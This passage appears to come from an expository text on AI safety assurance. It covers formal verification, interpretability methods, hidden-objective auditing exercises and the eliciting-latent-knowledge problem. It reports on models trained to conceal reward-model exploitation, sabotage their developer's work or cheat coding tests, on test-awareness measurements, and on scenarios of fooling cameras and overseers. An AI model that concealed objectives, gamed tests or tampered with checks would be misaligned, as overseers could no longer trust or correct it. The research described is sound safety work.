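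The AI could also learn a world model that a verifier can analyse. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must deliver packages in a warehouse without hitting anyone. After training mostly in the main corridor, the robot finds a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the training data did not include the forklifts that use it. If the system kept track of where its model was reliable, the verifier could refuse to certify the shortcut. In the formula, this means estimating d separately for each part of the warehouse. Delgrange presents this as a research agenda. Existing methods for verifying an agent while it learns either need an accurate model in advance or do not work in large environments.

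### When nobody can read the world model

A specification has to refer to things in the world model. If engineers wrote the model, it might have a variable for the amount of silicon in each stone, and the specification can set a limit on it. If the model is learned and nobody can read it, the engineers first need an ontology map to identify which pattern of numbers represents silicon. The verifier can prove that this pattern stays below some value, but not that it represents silicon. With an unreadable model, engineers therefore have to check what the specification means instead of what the AI's goal is, and a mistake may be harder to notice because it comes with a proof.

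One objection is that the proof could use a separate model that people can read, written by them or by an AI, instead of the AI's own model. Delgrange suggests that language models could write world models as short programs, which would be checked by a verifier and corrected using observations. The AI that controls the furnace could then model the world in any terms.

This approach works well where a readable model can be accurate enough. It especially suits cybersecurity, because a program's behaviour already has a mathematical definition. In many other areas, restricting the AI to effects in the readable model would give up the AI's better predictions, as searching for plans in the human's model does. If the AI's plans have effects outside the readable model, the proof does not cover them. For example, if a model of the furnace leaves out the solvent tanks, a proof that the factory makes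 diamond could be valid even though solvent is leaking into the groundwater. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* quotes a similar 1993 warning that formal methods are only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate hazards.

Engineers can reduce this risk by listing the assumptions behind a proof and monitoring whether they hold. For example, a chemical sensor could stop the furnace if silicon appeared in the gas. Such monitoring protects only against the failure of assumptions someone has written down.

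Hibbard (2015) predicted in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, first released in 2014, that AI systems would come to use models of the world that people could not read. He observed that a self-driving car's model was more precise than its passenger's but covered much less. It might include the car's distance from a stop sign, 9.31 metres, but nothing about the office where the passenger worked. Engineers had designed most of the model, so they could also specify how the car should respond to a cyclist.

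Hibbard contrasted the car with an imaginary AI that talks to everyone through electronic companions and learns how billions of people influence one another. No human could design or understand its model of society, so nobody could build in such detailed safeguards. He pictured the company's chief executive giving up and telling the AI to maximise profits. He was right that AI systems would learn models too large for anyone to hold in mind, but such models can still use many concepts that people recognise.

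### What undecidability rules out

Computer science seems to offer a more basic objection to proving that an AI is safe. Under *Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves in a given way, if some programs behave that way and others don't.

To illustrate the proof with the factory, suppose an algorithm could always tell whether a control program would ever add silicon to the gas. Take any other program, P, and write a control program that runs P in isolation and adds silicon if and only if P finishes. Running the algorithm on this control program would show whether P ever finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the supposed algorithm cannot exist.

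More recent results apply similar reasoning to AI safety. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that extra computing power does not remove this limit, because a single case can contain more information than a fixed formal system can capture. The result applies to any formal system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer could list.

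Engineers can still prove that a particular program is safe. A verifier can approve a program when it finds a proof and answer "unknown" otherwise. It will fail to approve some safe programs, but it will never approve one that breaks the specification. Overseers need only one safe program that does the job, and they can require its designers to write it in a way that makes a proof possible, for example by limiting how many times each loop can run. MIRI lists flight control systems, pacemakers and compilers among the software that engineers have formally verified, in whole or in part.

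Rice's theorem does not apply to a single pass through a network of fixed size with a limited input, because the network always stops after a known number of operations. A verifier could in principle try every input, but there are far too many to do so in practice. Even at 100 by 100 pixels, there are about 10³⁰¹⁰ possible black-and-white images.

The difficulty of writing the specification is a stronger objection to guaranteed-safe AI than undecidability. Undecidability results concern properties that are already defined exactly. An algorithm that could decide every such property would still not help overseers who could not define "the patient is well".

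### Assurance without proof

Hibbard recognised that ethical properties of AI systems would be hard to prove. He proposed instead estimating and minimising the probability of failure, including the chance that a system would come to violate its designers' intentions. This is closer to how engineers treat aircraft, but it leaves open how anyone could justify a very low estimate.

Bloomfield and Rushby explain why testing alone cannot show that a system is safe enough. A catastrophic failure in a commercial aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion hours of flight. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance of another n hours without failure is only about 50%. Engineers would therefore need about a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, testing would still take more than a century.

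Aircraft engineers can manage with much less testing because they also examine the design. Suppose they are confident, with probability q, that a system has no faults and so will never fail. If it does have a fault, let x be the chance that it would still get through n hours of testing, and assume that its failure rate stays constant. After n hours without a failure, the chance that it will fail in the next 10n hours is

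(1 − q)·x·(1 − x¹⁰) / [q + (1 − q)·x].

The engineers don't know x, so the table gives the result for the least favourable value.

| Confidence that there are no faults (q) | Highest chance of failure in the next 10n hours |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.7% |
| 95% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 10% | 84% |

Most of the assurance comes from q. If q is 95%, the chance of failure cannot exceed 5%, even without tests. Engineers can also begin cautiously. If they need 100,000 hours without failure in the first year, they might test for 10,000 hours beforehand and use the first year's record to justify the second. This assumes that the system will keep behaving as it has so far, which would be a poor assumption for an AI that recognised the tests.

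Nobody can justify a high value of q by examining the design of an opaque AI. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the necessary understanding infeasible at present, and they call guaranteed-safe AI speculative. They would trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems, called *guards*, that can detect danger and intervene. In the factory, a guard could be a valve that closes when a chemical sensor detects silicon. Engineers could examine every part of it using conventional methods, and it would work whatever the AI's goal was.

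However, guards need clear requirements, and many have to recognise complicated things. A self-driving car's guard has to identify other vehicles, which usually requires another trained network. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest combining different kinds of guard and placing simpler guards around those that use AI. This arrangement is easier for a furnace than for a hospital, where a guard that had to judge whether a patient was well would need a learned model.

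## Reading concepts inside a trained network

Training stores whatever goal an AI has in the weights of its network, so overseers can look for it there. They can see every number in the network, including its *activations*, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as they process an input. Anyone who runs the crystal factory's AI can record these lists, compare them and change them in the middle of a calculation. But overseers don't know which numbers, if any, represent a diamond. Researchers have several ways to search activations for human concepts without relying on the AI's own answers.

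### Linear probes

To find out whether the factory's AI represents a stone as diamond, researchers could collect cases in which a laboratory has identified the stone, record the activations h in each case, and train a *linear probe*. This is a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability:

p(h) = σ(w·h + b),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training chooses w and b so that p(h) is close to 1 for diamond and close to 0 for other stones. A probe succeeds if it classifies new cases correctly. The method presupposes that people already have the concept and can label examples of it, and that a weighted sum can pick out the network's version of it.

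A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that tracks the labels, but the network may not use that information. The labels may also track more than one thing. If every stone in the examples that passes the jeweller's test is diamond, a probe for "diamond" may instead detect "passes the test". If the people who label the stones can't tell moissanite from diamond, the probe may learn to predict what such people would conclude.

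Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They gave a language model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the activations, h⁺ and h⁻. Then they trained a probe to minimise the average of

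[p(h⁺) + p(h⁻) − 1]² + min(p(h⁺), p(h⁻))².

The first term pushes the two probabilities to sum to 1, and the second stops the probe from assigning 50% to both. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

But many properties besides truth behave this way. If a probe gives 1 to the answer that most people would choose and 0 to the other, both terms are zero whether or not most people are right. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can get a perfect score by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. When they added one of two random words to each prompt, the probe often picked out the word instead of the answer. In the same year, Levinstein and Herrmann found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that probes they had trained on simple true and false statements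 did badly on negated statements, which a probe that had found truth should have handled.

Later results were more encouraging. Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023) used the models described earlier, which answer accurately for "Alice" and use an unreliable rule of thumb for "Bob". They trained probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's, to test whether the right answer was still present inside the model when it was about to give the wrong one. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the two contexts, and 75% when the new questions were harder than those used in training. The 75% figure is more useful because the harder questions stand in for those that overseers cannot label. However, the researchers knew all the answers and had deliberately built the models with two separate ways of answering.

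### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find a concept that someone has thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* learns its own list of candidates, often many thousands of them, from unlabelled activations. It computes how strongly each candidate, or *feature*, is present, and then rebuilds the activations from the features alone:

f = ReLU(Eh + b), ĥ = Df + c.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise

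‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ,

where the second term penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once. A good one rebuilds the activations accurately from a few active features. People, or another AI, then read the passages in which a feature is most active and give it a name.

The method assumes that activations are sums of a few separable parts, and that a reader can recognise what the passages activating a feature have in common. A feature that tracks an unfamiliar regularity in crystal growth might be active on furnace records that seem to people to have nothing in common, so it would stay on the list without a name.

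Results have been mixed even for familiar concepts. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests better than probes built on these features, and it gave the technique lower priority.

### Changing something and watching the result

A concept that appears in the activations may have no effect on what the AI does. Researchers can test this by altering the concept in the activations and checking whether the AI's behavior changes.

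*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) examines an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns a point the first time it completes each of 22 tasks, such as collecting a diamond, which requires an iron pickaxe. Part of its network estimates how much reward is still to come. The researchers took saved moments from the game and added or removed a diamond and a pickaxe, changing nothing else. The estimate was highest with both the diamond and the pickaxe in 95.61% of cases. This suggests that the network had not merely associated diamonds with reward, since a diamond by itself would then have raised the estimate.

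The estimates also helped to explain why the agent ended 69% of its games by walking into lava. The estimate was usually negative just before these deaths. The agent lost points for losing health but not for dying in lava, and when Naderi and colleagues added a penalty for dying, it stopped walking into lava. With this method, people have to specify both the change and the expected result, which is easy in a game built from a few dozen kinds of human-designed object.

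Naderi and colleagues changed the agent's inputs, but researchers can also change activations directly, which they call *steering*. They compute a direction v for a concept, often by subtracting the activations on one set of prompts from those on a contrasting set, and replace the activations h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. If v represents the concept, behaviour should change as predicted. However, steering can produce false signs of the behaviour that researchers are looking for. In Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues' *AuditBench* (2026), a test of methods for finding hidden behaviours, models steered towards honesty often admitted to misconduct that they had not been trained to commit. Investigators followed these false leads and found the real hidden behaviour in 22.3% of attempts, compared with 35.5% when they only talked to the model.

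### Decoders that put activations into words

The newest methods train a language model to read another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) gave a copy of the original model prompts with activations in place of some of the words, followed by a question in plain English. They trained this copy, the oracle, on about a million examples with known answers. Some questions were about instructions the original model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required the oracle to name the words just before or after the point the activations came from.

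Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracle on models with secrets, including twenty that had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. An answer counted as correct if it matched the one they already had. The researchers warn that the oracle often guesses wrongly and answers even when it has little evidence, because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty.

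An oracle can also answer correctly without using anything beyond what is in the transcript. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that it may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reading activations can beat reading the transcript only where the activations contain something that the input does not. A secret learned in training meets this condition, so the secret-word test is fair.

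An oracle needs questions and training examples with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed both requirements. They train two language models together. The first writes a description z of an activation h, and the second tries to rebuild h from the description alone. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

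FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their decoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8. The method presupposes that words can carry most of what matters in an activation.

The decoder's descriptions have led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. The descriptions kept mentioning Russian well before the reply began, as though the model were treating the user as a Russian speaker despite the English. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found translated questions paired with untranslated answers.

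Researchers can also edit a description and turn it back into activations, which allows a causal test. In one experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but a note in the prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted the difference into a steering direction and applied it at one point in the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The effect is fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce the original behaviour through the public version of the model.

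Many of the descriptions' details are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of the Opus 4.6 decoder's claims about a text's theme were plausible, but only 24% of its claims about details were. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims recurring at several points in the text were more likely to be true, so they look for recurring themes and disregard isolated details.

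Decoders also work, to some extent, on models they were not trained on. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied decoders unchanged to twelve modified models that concealed a secret word, and the word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of positions. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to identify things such as the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essay, so the network contained information that ordinary questions did not elicit.

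### Searching for a planted objective

The closest thing to the overseers' real task is an exercise in which one team gives a model a secret objective and others try to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran one in 2025, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 flaws in *reward models*, the programs that score an AI's answers during training in place of human raters. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the flaws and trained it to conceal this. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, not just a list of habits.

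Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this.

| Team | What it could use | Found the objective? | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training data, weights, sparse autoencoders | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Training data, weights, sparse autoencoders | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | Training data, weights, no sparse autoencoders | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | No | Over 70 |

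Team 1 succeeded because one researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. One of those features led to the invented documents. Team 3 found the same documents by writing the opening words of the model's replies, noticing which terms recurred, and searching the training data for them. Marks and colleagues found that an ordinary search by meaning could have replaced Team 1's method. So in this exercise, the autoencoder mainly made the training data quicker to search, and access to the data mattered more.

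Real training data may contain no such documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave a similar model to an AI auditor with no access to the data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor found the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts with a decoder and in less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. The result also depended on the layer, since the output of decoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned the habits but never reward models.

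*AuditBench* compares tools more broadly, using 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI investigator makes ten guesses about each model. When it could only converse with the model, its guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without examining the network. It used another AI to write many fragments of text for the model to continue, and the continuations sometimes revealed material from the model's training. Interpretability tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but slightly lowered it on models with stronger training in concealment.

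The investigator often had the evidence but did not draw the right conclusion from it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. Its active features included some representing the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that noticing a clue is easier than forming the right hypothesis from it.

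Questioning can be enough when a model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to conceal it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. Within two hours, a researcher working with an automated auditor correctly classified all five models as saboteurs or harmless from their behaviour. The automated auditor alone would have caught only one saboteur, because its summaries buried the incriminating examples among thousands of others. Interpretability has the most to add where a model conceals its objective and nobody can search the training data, but it still fails there far more often than it succeeds.

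### When an internal state counts as a belief or a goal

Marks and colleagues define an objective by behaviour. A model has one if it acts consistently with pursuing it in many settings, including new ones, whether or not the network represents it anywhere. Overseers who find a suggestive pattern in the activations need a different kind of standard. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for calling an internal state a belief:

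- *Accuracy*: on matters that the model is in a position to know about, the state usually matches the facts.
- *Coherence*: the states fit together logically. If the network represents "this stone is diamond" as very likely, it represents "this stone is not diamond" as unlikely.
- *Uniformity*: the network represents truth in the same way across subjects, from gemstones to geography.
- *Use*: the state affects what the model does.

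The early truth probes were somewhat accurate, but they had trouble with negation, which counts against the coherence of the states they read. However accurate a probe is, only an intervention can establish that the network uses the state it reads. A state may meet these requirements for belief to different degrees, so there may be no sharp point at which it becomes a belief.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers points out another gap. Most methods find concepts, but a belief or desire is an attitude towards a whole proposition, such as "this stone is diamond". A "diamond" feature might be active because the AI believes that a stone is diamond, because it wants to make a diamond, or because somebody mentioned diamonds. Chalmers proposes, as a long-term aim, building systems that log an AI's beliefs, goals and probabilities as they change.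 He thinks current methods achieve only parts of this.

Showing that a state is part of an AI's goal takes separate evidence from showing what the state represents. A state that represents diamond is a good candidate if the AI chooses actions it expects to produce diamond, and if altering the state changes those choices but not the AI's predictions about furnaces and gases. Interventions can also help when an observer has to know an AI's goals to infer its beliefs, and its beliefs to infer its goals. In the experiment with even numbers, the researchers changed what the model represented about the reward and its choice changed too, which is evidence that the reward had been guiding the choice, at least in that setting.

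### Concepts that nobody can label

In nearly all of these experiments, people already knew the correct answer, whether it was the secret word, the essay writer's native language or the planted objective. This creates a *selection problem*, because a method checked only on concepts people can label may work much less well on concepts they cannot.

Testing a method on more labelled concepts would not show how well it reads concepts that have no human label. Suppose a method correctly reads 95% of the labelled concepts in a network, and 30% of the concepts that matter have no label. Its overall success rate could be anywhere from 66.5%, if it misreads all the unlabelled ones, to 96.5%, if it reads them all correctly. More tests on labelled concepts would make the 95% estimate more precise but leave most of that range. Nobody knows the true share of unlabelled concepts. Researchers have found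 human chess concepts in the game-playing system AlphaZero, but this does not show how much of its play those concepts account for.

Descriptions of a network's activations can be scored without labels, by how well the activations can be reconstructed from them, but a good score does not guarantee that the descriptions are true. Before decoders learn to reconstruct activations, researchers train them on another AI's guesses about what a model might be thinking as it reads a text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested the effect of asking for false guesses instead. The resulting decoder scored 0.68 for reconstruction, against 0.70 for a normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even the normal decoder's share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% as its reconstruction improved.

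One possible explanation is that both decoders correctly quoted the last word of the text, which may be enough to rebuild most of the activation. Another is that the false claims varied regularly enough with the text for the second model to learn to read them as a code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found a similar pattern in a very small model, where 48% of a decoder's words were grounded in the activation but only 6% were true of the text. These experiments used much weaker models than Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 decoder made far more plausible claims despite a lower reconstruction score of 0.61, which also suggests that reconstruction is a poor guide to truth.

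Bazzani and Mossing made descriptions more accurate by having an AI judge reward true claims and penalise false ones. The judge could only assess claims that it could check against the text, which excludes claims about the model's unspoken reasoning, so it is unclear whether those improved too. Decoders also write in human language. If the factory's AI used a concept with no human equivalent, the decoder might substitute the nearest familiar word, and readers would have no sign that anything was missing.

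### Reading only what matters for safety

Overseers may need to read only a few facts from the network, such as whether the AI expects anyone to check its work, represents its own report as false, or is planning to disable a sensor. People have these concepts, and an AI trained on human writing very probably does too.

The best evidence for this approach concerns whether models are aware of being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions at 50 random points in each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as showing awareness if any description referred to a test. Anthropic reports signs of awareness on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The measure rose when researchers steered the model towards awareness and tended to fall when they made the tests more realistic, although nobody can observe directly what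 the model believed. It is better for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model is suspicious. In one test, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly expressed awareness, because the 50 points usually missed the relevant passage.

This reply is strongest against deception. An AI that deliberately hides a solvent leak has to represent that its overseers would object, even if they cannot understand how it makes diamond. The reply is weaker against harm that the AI isn't hiding. If the AI has no concept that links the leak to anything people care about, a search for deceptive thoughts will correctly find none, even though the solvent will reach the groundwater.

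### How much reliability to expect

Researchers disagree about how reliable these methods will become. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. A month later, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI and should be one safeguard among several. The results since fit Nanda's view better. Anthropic itself tries to corroborate a decoder's descriptions with other methods before fully trusting them.

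The audits give a rough idea of what a clean result is worth. Let p be the probability, before an audit, that a model has a hidden objective, and s the chance that the audit would find it. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability after a clean result is

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

The table assumes that p is 10% and that follow-up tests can tell the investigator's right guesses from its wrong ones.

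| Audit | Chance of finding the problem | Probability of a problem after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder, no training data | 15% | 8.6% |
| *AuditBench*, conversation only | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| *AuditBench*, best tool | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| *AuditBench*, best tool on the easiest models | 86.6% | 1.5% |

Overseers of a real model would not know which row applied to it. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which of their training methods best resembles how a future model might come to hide something. Their models may also be unusually easy to read, because researchers planted each behaviour through narrow training.

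A positive finding can be worth much more, because people can check it. When the decoder's descriptions kept mentioning Russian, the researchers could search the training data for a cause instead of trusting the decoder. Once they found the mismatched answers, the evidence no longer depended on anyone's reading of the activations.

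## Asking the AI: honest reports and simulated human answers

The crystal factory's AI may predict very accurately what will happen to each stone, so its overseers could ask it whether the stones are diamond without reading its activations or understanding how it models crystals. But they would need a reason to think its answers reflect its world model and not just what they expect to hear.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows about facts its overseers cannot check. Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set it out in a 2021 report whose main example is a guarded diamond.

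### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. Its owners don't know how to operate the machinery well enough to stop a skilled robber, so they let an AI do it. The AI chooses its actions in three steps:

1. A *predictor* takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera would record next.
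2. Another model, trained on people's ratings of such videos, estimates how good this one would look to them.
3. A search tries many sequences and picks the one whose predicted video gets the highest rating.

People can judge a video even if they can't follow the actions behind it. But a video may show a diamond because the diamond is there, because someone has replaced it with a fake, or because someone has interfered with the camera. The search gives plans that lead to any of these outcomes the same rating because their videos look the same.

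When a plan involves tampering, the predictor must represent the tampering somehow to predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond. If the owners could ask the predictor "Is the diamond still in the room?" and get an honest "no", they could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a component that answers human questions from the predictor's internal state. The obvious way to train it is on cases that people find easy. For example, a weak AI could operate the vault, so that any tampering would be clumsy and people could see exactly what had happened. The reporter might then also answer honestly in cases that people cannot judge.

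### Two reporters with the same score

To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the AI and its owners both reason with *Bayes nets*. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, which show how the variables depend on one another. Given the values of some variables, it gives probabilities for the rest.

The owners' net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The AI's net might instead have a variable for each point in space, with a value that gives what is at that point.

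A *direct translator* is a reporter that converts the AI's conclusions into the owners' terms. It looks through the points until it finds the diamond, then checks which of the owners' options covers that point. In effect, it answers questions using the correct ontology map.

A *human simulator* takes only the actions and the predicted video from the AI's net. It then uses the owners' net to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

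| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robber fails | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond openly | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| The robber hangs a crooked photograph in front of the camera | The photograph's edge | No | No |
| The robber leaves a perfect fake | What looks like the diamond | No | Yes |

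The training data can include cases like the first three, and both reporters answer those perfectly. People cannot label the last case correctly, so it is missing from the data or, worse, has the wrong label. The labels come from people watching videos, and the human simulator reproduces that process. If those people make a mistake, the simulator gives the same wrong answer and scores better than the direct translator.

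If training produces a human simulator, asking it questions adds no protection, because the search will still favour plans that fool people. In the crystal factory, such a reporter would label moissanite as diamond whenever the overseers would have thought it was diamond.

### Looking for better labels

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" looks for a possible AI, however unlikely, on which the method would fail. To win, the breaker must describe a reporter that gives a clearly wrong answer to a plain question, even though the AI understands the question and its predictor represents the right answer.

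In the early proposals, the builder looks for labels that a human simulator would get wrong. One proposal is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could discover. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer thinks to check only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds no sign that they were used. A reporter that simulates this observer will give the wrong answer.

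The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a much more thorough human, who checks for all hundred flaws. This reporter does as well as the direct translator on any trick that a person could devise. It fails only when the AI uses something that no human knows, such as an obscure property of transistors that lets it corrupt the camera's memory.

AI assistants could perhaps teach people about transistors, and Christiano and colleagues grant the optimistic assumption that the assistants would be honest and effective. But training a network to predict something may take much less compute than working out an explanation that people can follow. For instance, training an AI to explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more compute than training one that only predicts the fold. ARC wanted a method that needs little more compute than training the original AI. Within that limit,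 the AI might still know things that the best-informed humans did not, and a reporter that simulated those humans would not report those things.

The builder then suggests that people skip the explanations and adopt whatever changes to their own Bayes net would make their predictions most accurate. But the most accurate net may not contain variables such as "diamond" or "robber", so people could predict very well what the camera will show and still be unable to tell where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens giving us the program that simulates our universe. We could run it and watch ourselves walking around, but we would still have to work out which parts of the program were people. The right match might be obvious once someone found it, but nobody has described how to recognise it in every possible net, so the proposal still leaves ontology identification unsolved.

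### Penalising the human simulator

If no labels can separate the two reporters, training might still prefer the direct translator for some other reason. Developers can add a penalty to the score, so that training minimises

errors + λ × penalty,

where λ sets the penalty's weight. Since both reporters make no errors, the one with the smaller penalty wins.

Penalising complexity can favour a direct translator over a human simulator, because the translator needs only a dictionary, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people think. But the dictionary gets longer as the AI's model gets more detailed, so the simulator can end up simpler. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. In their example, the AI models every cell, while humans see only how many cells are alive in each large block and think in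 terms of a few kinds of moving object. A direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so patterns with twice as many cells need about twice as much storage. A human simulator needs the rules for how the objects behave, and these grow more slowly, so the simulator is simpler if the objects are large enough.

**Computation time.** The simulator has to infer everything from the video, while the translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, so a penalty on computation would seem to favour the translator. But if the AI's net had ten trillion variables, even looking up an answer could be slow, and the simulator may not need to do much inference in the cases that people can label. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less decisive than the earlier ones, because someone might design training cases hard enough to give the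 translator a lasting advantage.

**Downstream variables.** The predictor computes the video last. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the robber takes the diamond, but the simulator needs the predicted video. Developers could therefore penalise reporters for using variables that the predictor computes late. The breaker responds with a case in which a robber first makes the camera show a diamond permanently, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the robber has altered the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it is safe is not yet settled. A reporter that answers as soon as either question is settled will be faster than the translator, and will report that the diamond is safe.

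**Use with other predictors.** A translator depends on what each variable in one particular predictor means, while a simulator works with any predictor that outputs a video. Penalising reporters that work with many predictors might therefore help. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by storing a description of the right predictor and giving nonsensical answers when attached to any other. The description would be short if the predictor was simple, as a model based on a few laws of physics might be.

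**Inconsistency.** A simulator's answers may look reasonable one at a time but form a strange pattern together. Suppose that a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him, and that some plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory. The AI's model predicts that these plans have a 49% chance of corrupting the camera so that the diamond looks safe, and a 1% chance of stopping the robber. People, who don't know that the memory access matters, give each event a 1% chance.

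The diamond will look safe about half the time. Whenever it does, a simulated human considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely. The human hardly ever concludes that both happened, since either would explain the video. Averaged over all these plans, the two reporters give the following probabilities:

| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond really safe | Both | Both, if the two were independent |
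|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | Under 1% | 6% |

The simulator almost never reports both tampering and safety. This pattern comes from how people reason about the video, not from anything in the vault, so training could penalise it. A more elaborate simulator might escape the penalty by adjusting its answers until the pattern disappeared. The extra work would depend mostly on the size of the human model, so with a large enough predictor, simulating could still be easier than translating. Christiano and colleagues called this last argument "very far from watertight" and thought that some consistency check might work.

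They did not conclude that the problem was unsolvable. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case.

### Truthful and honest answers

In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues published a formal version of the problem. They use *causal influence diagrams*, which are Bayes nets where some variables are an agent's decisions and others are its rewards. An arrow from a variable into a decision means the agent can see that variable when it decides. One diagram describes how the world works, and another describes what the agent believes.

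Suppose that someone asks the agent for the value of a variable Y, and let D be its answer. The answer is *truthful* if D = Y. It is *honest* if the agent considers no other value more probable:

P_A(Y = D | o) ≥ P_A(Y = y | o) for every value y,

where o is what the agent observes and P_A is probability according to the agent's own model.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge offside, and the linesmen are right 99% of the time. If they make a mistake and the referee repeats it, the decision is honest but untruthful. Another referee wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes and overrules a correct call. That decision is also honest and untruthful, but the fault is in the referee's own model.

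An evaluator who tries to reward true answers can only reward those that match their own best guess. This limits an approach to training for honesty that otherwise seems sensible, since an agent with a good enough model, and enough information to settle the question, is truthful exactly when it is honest.

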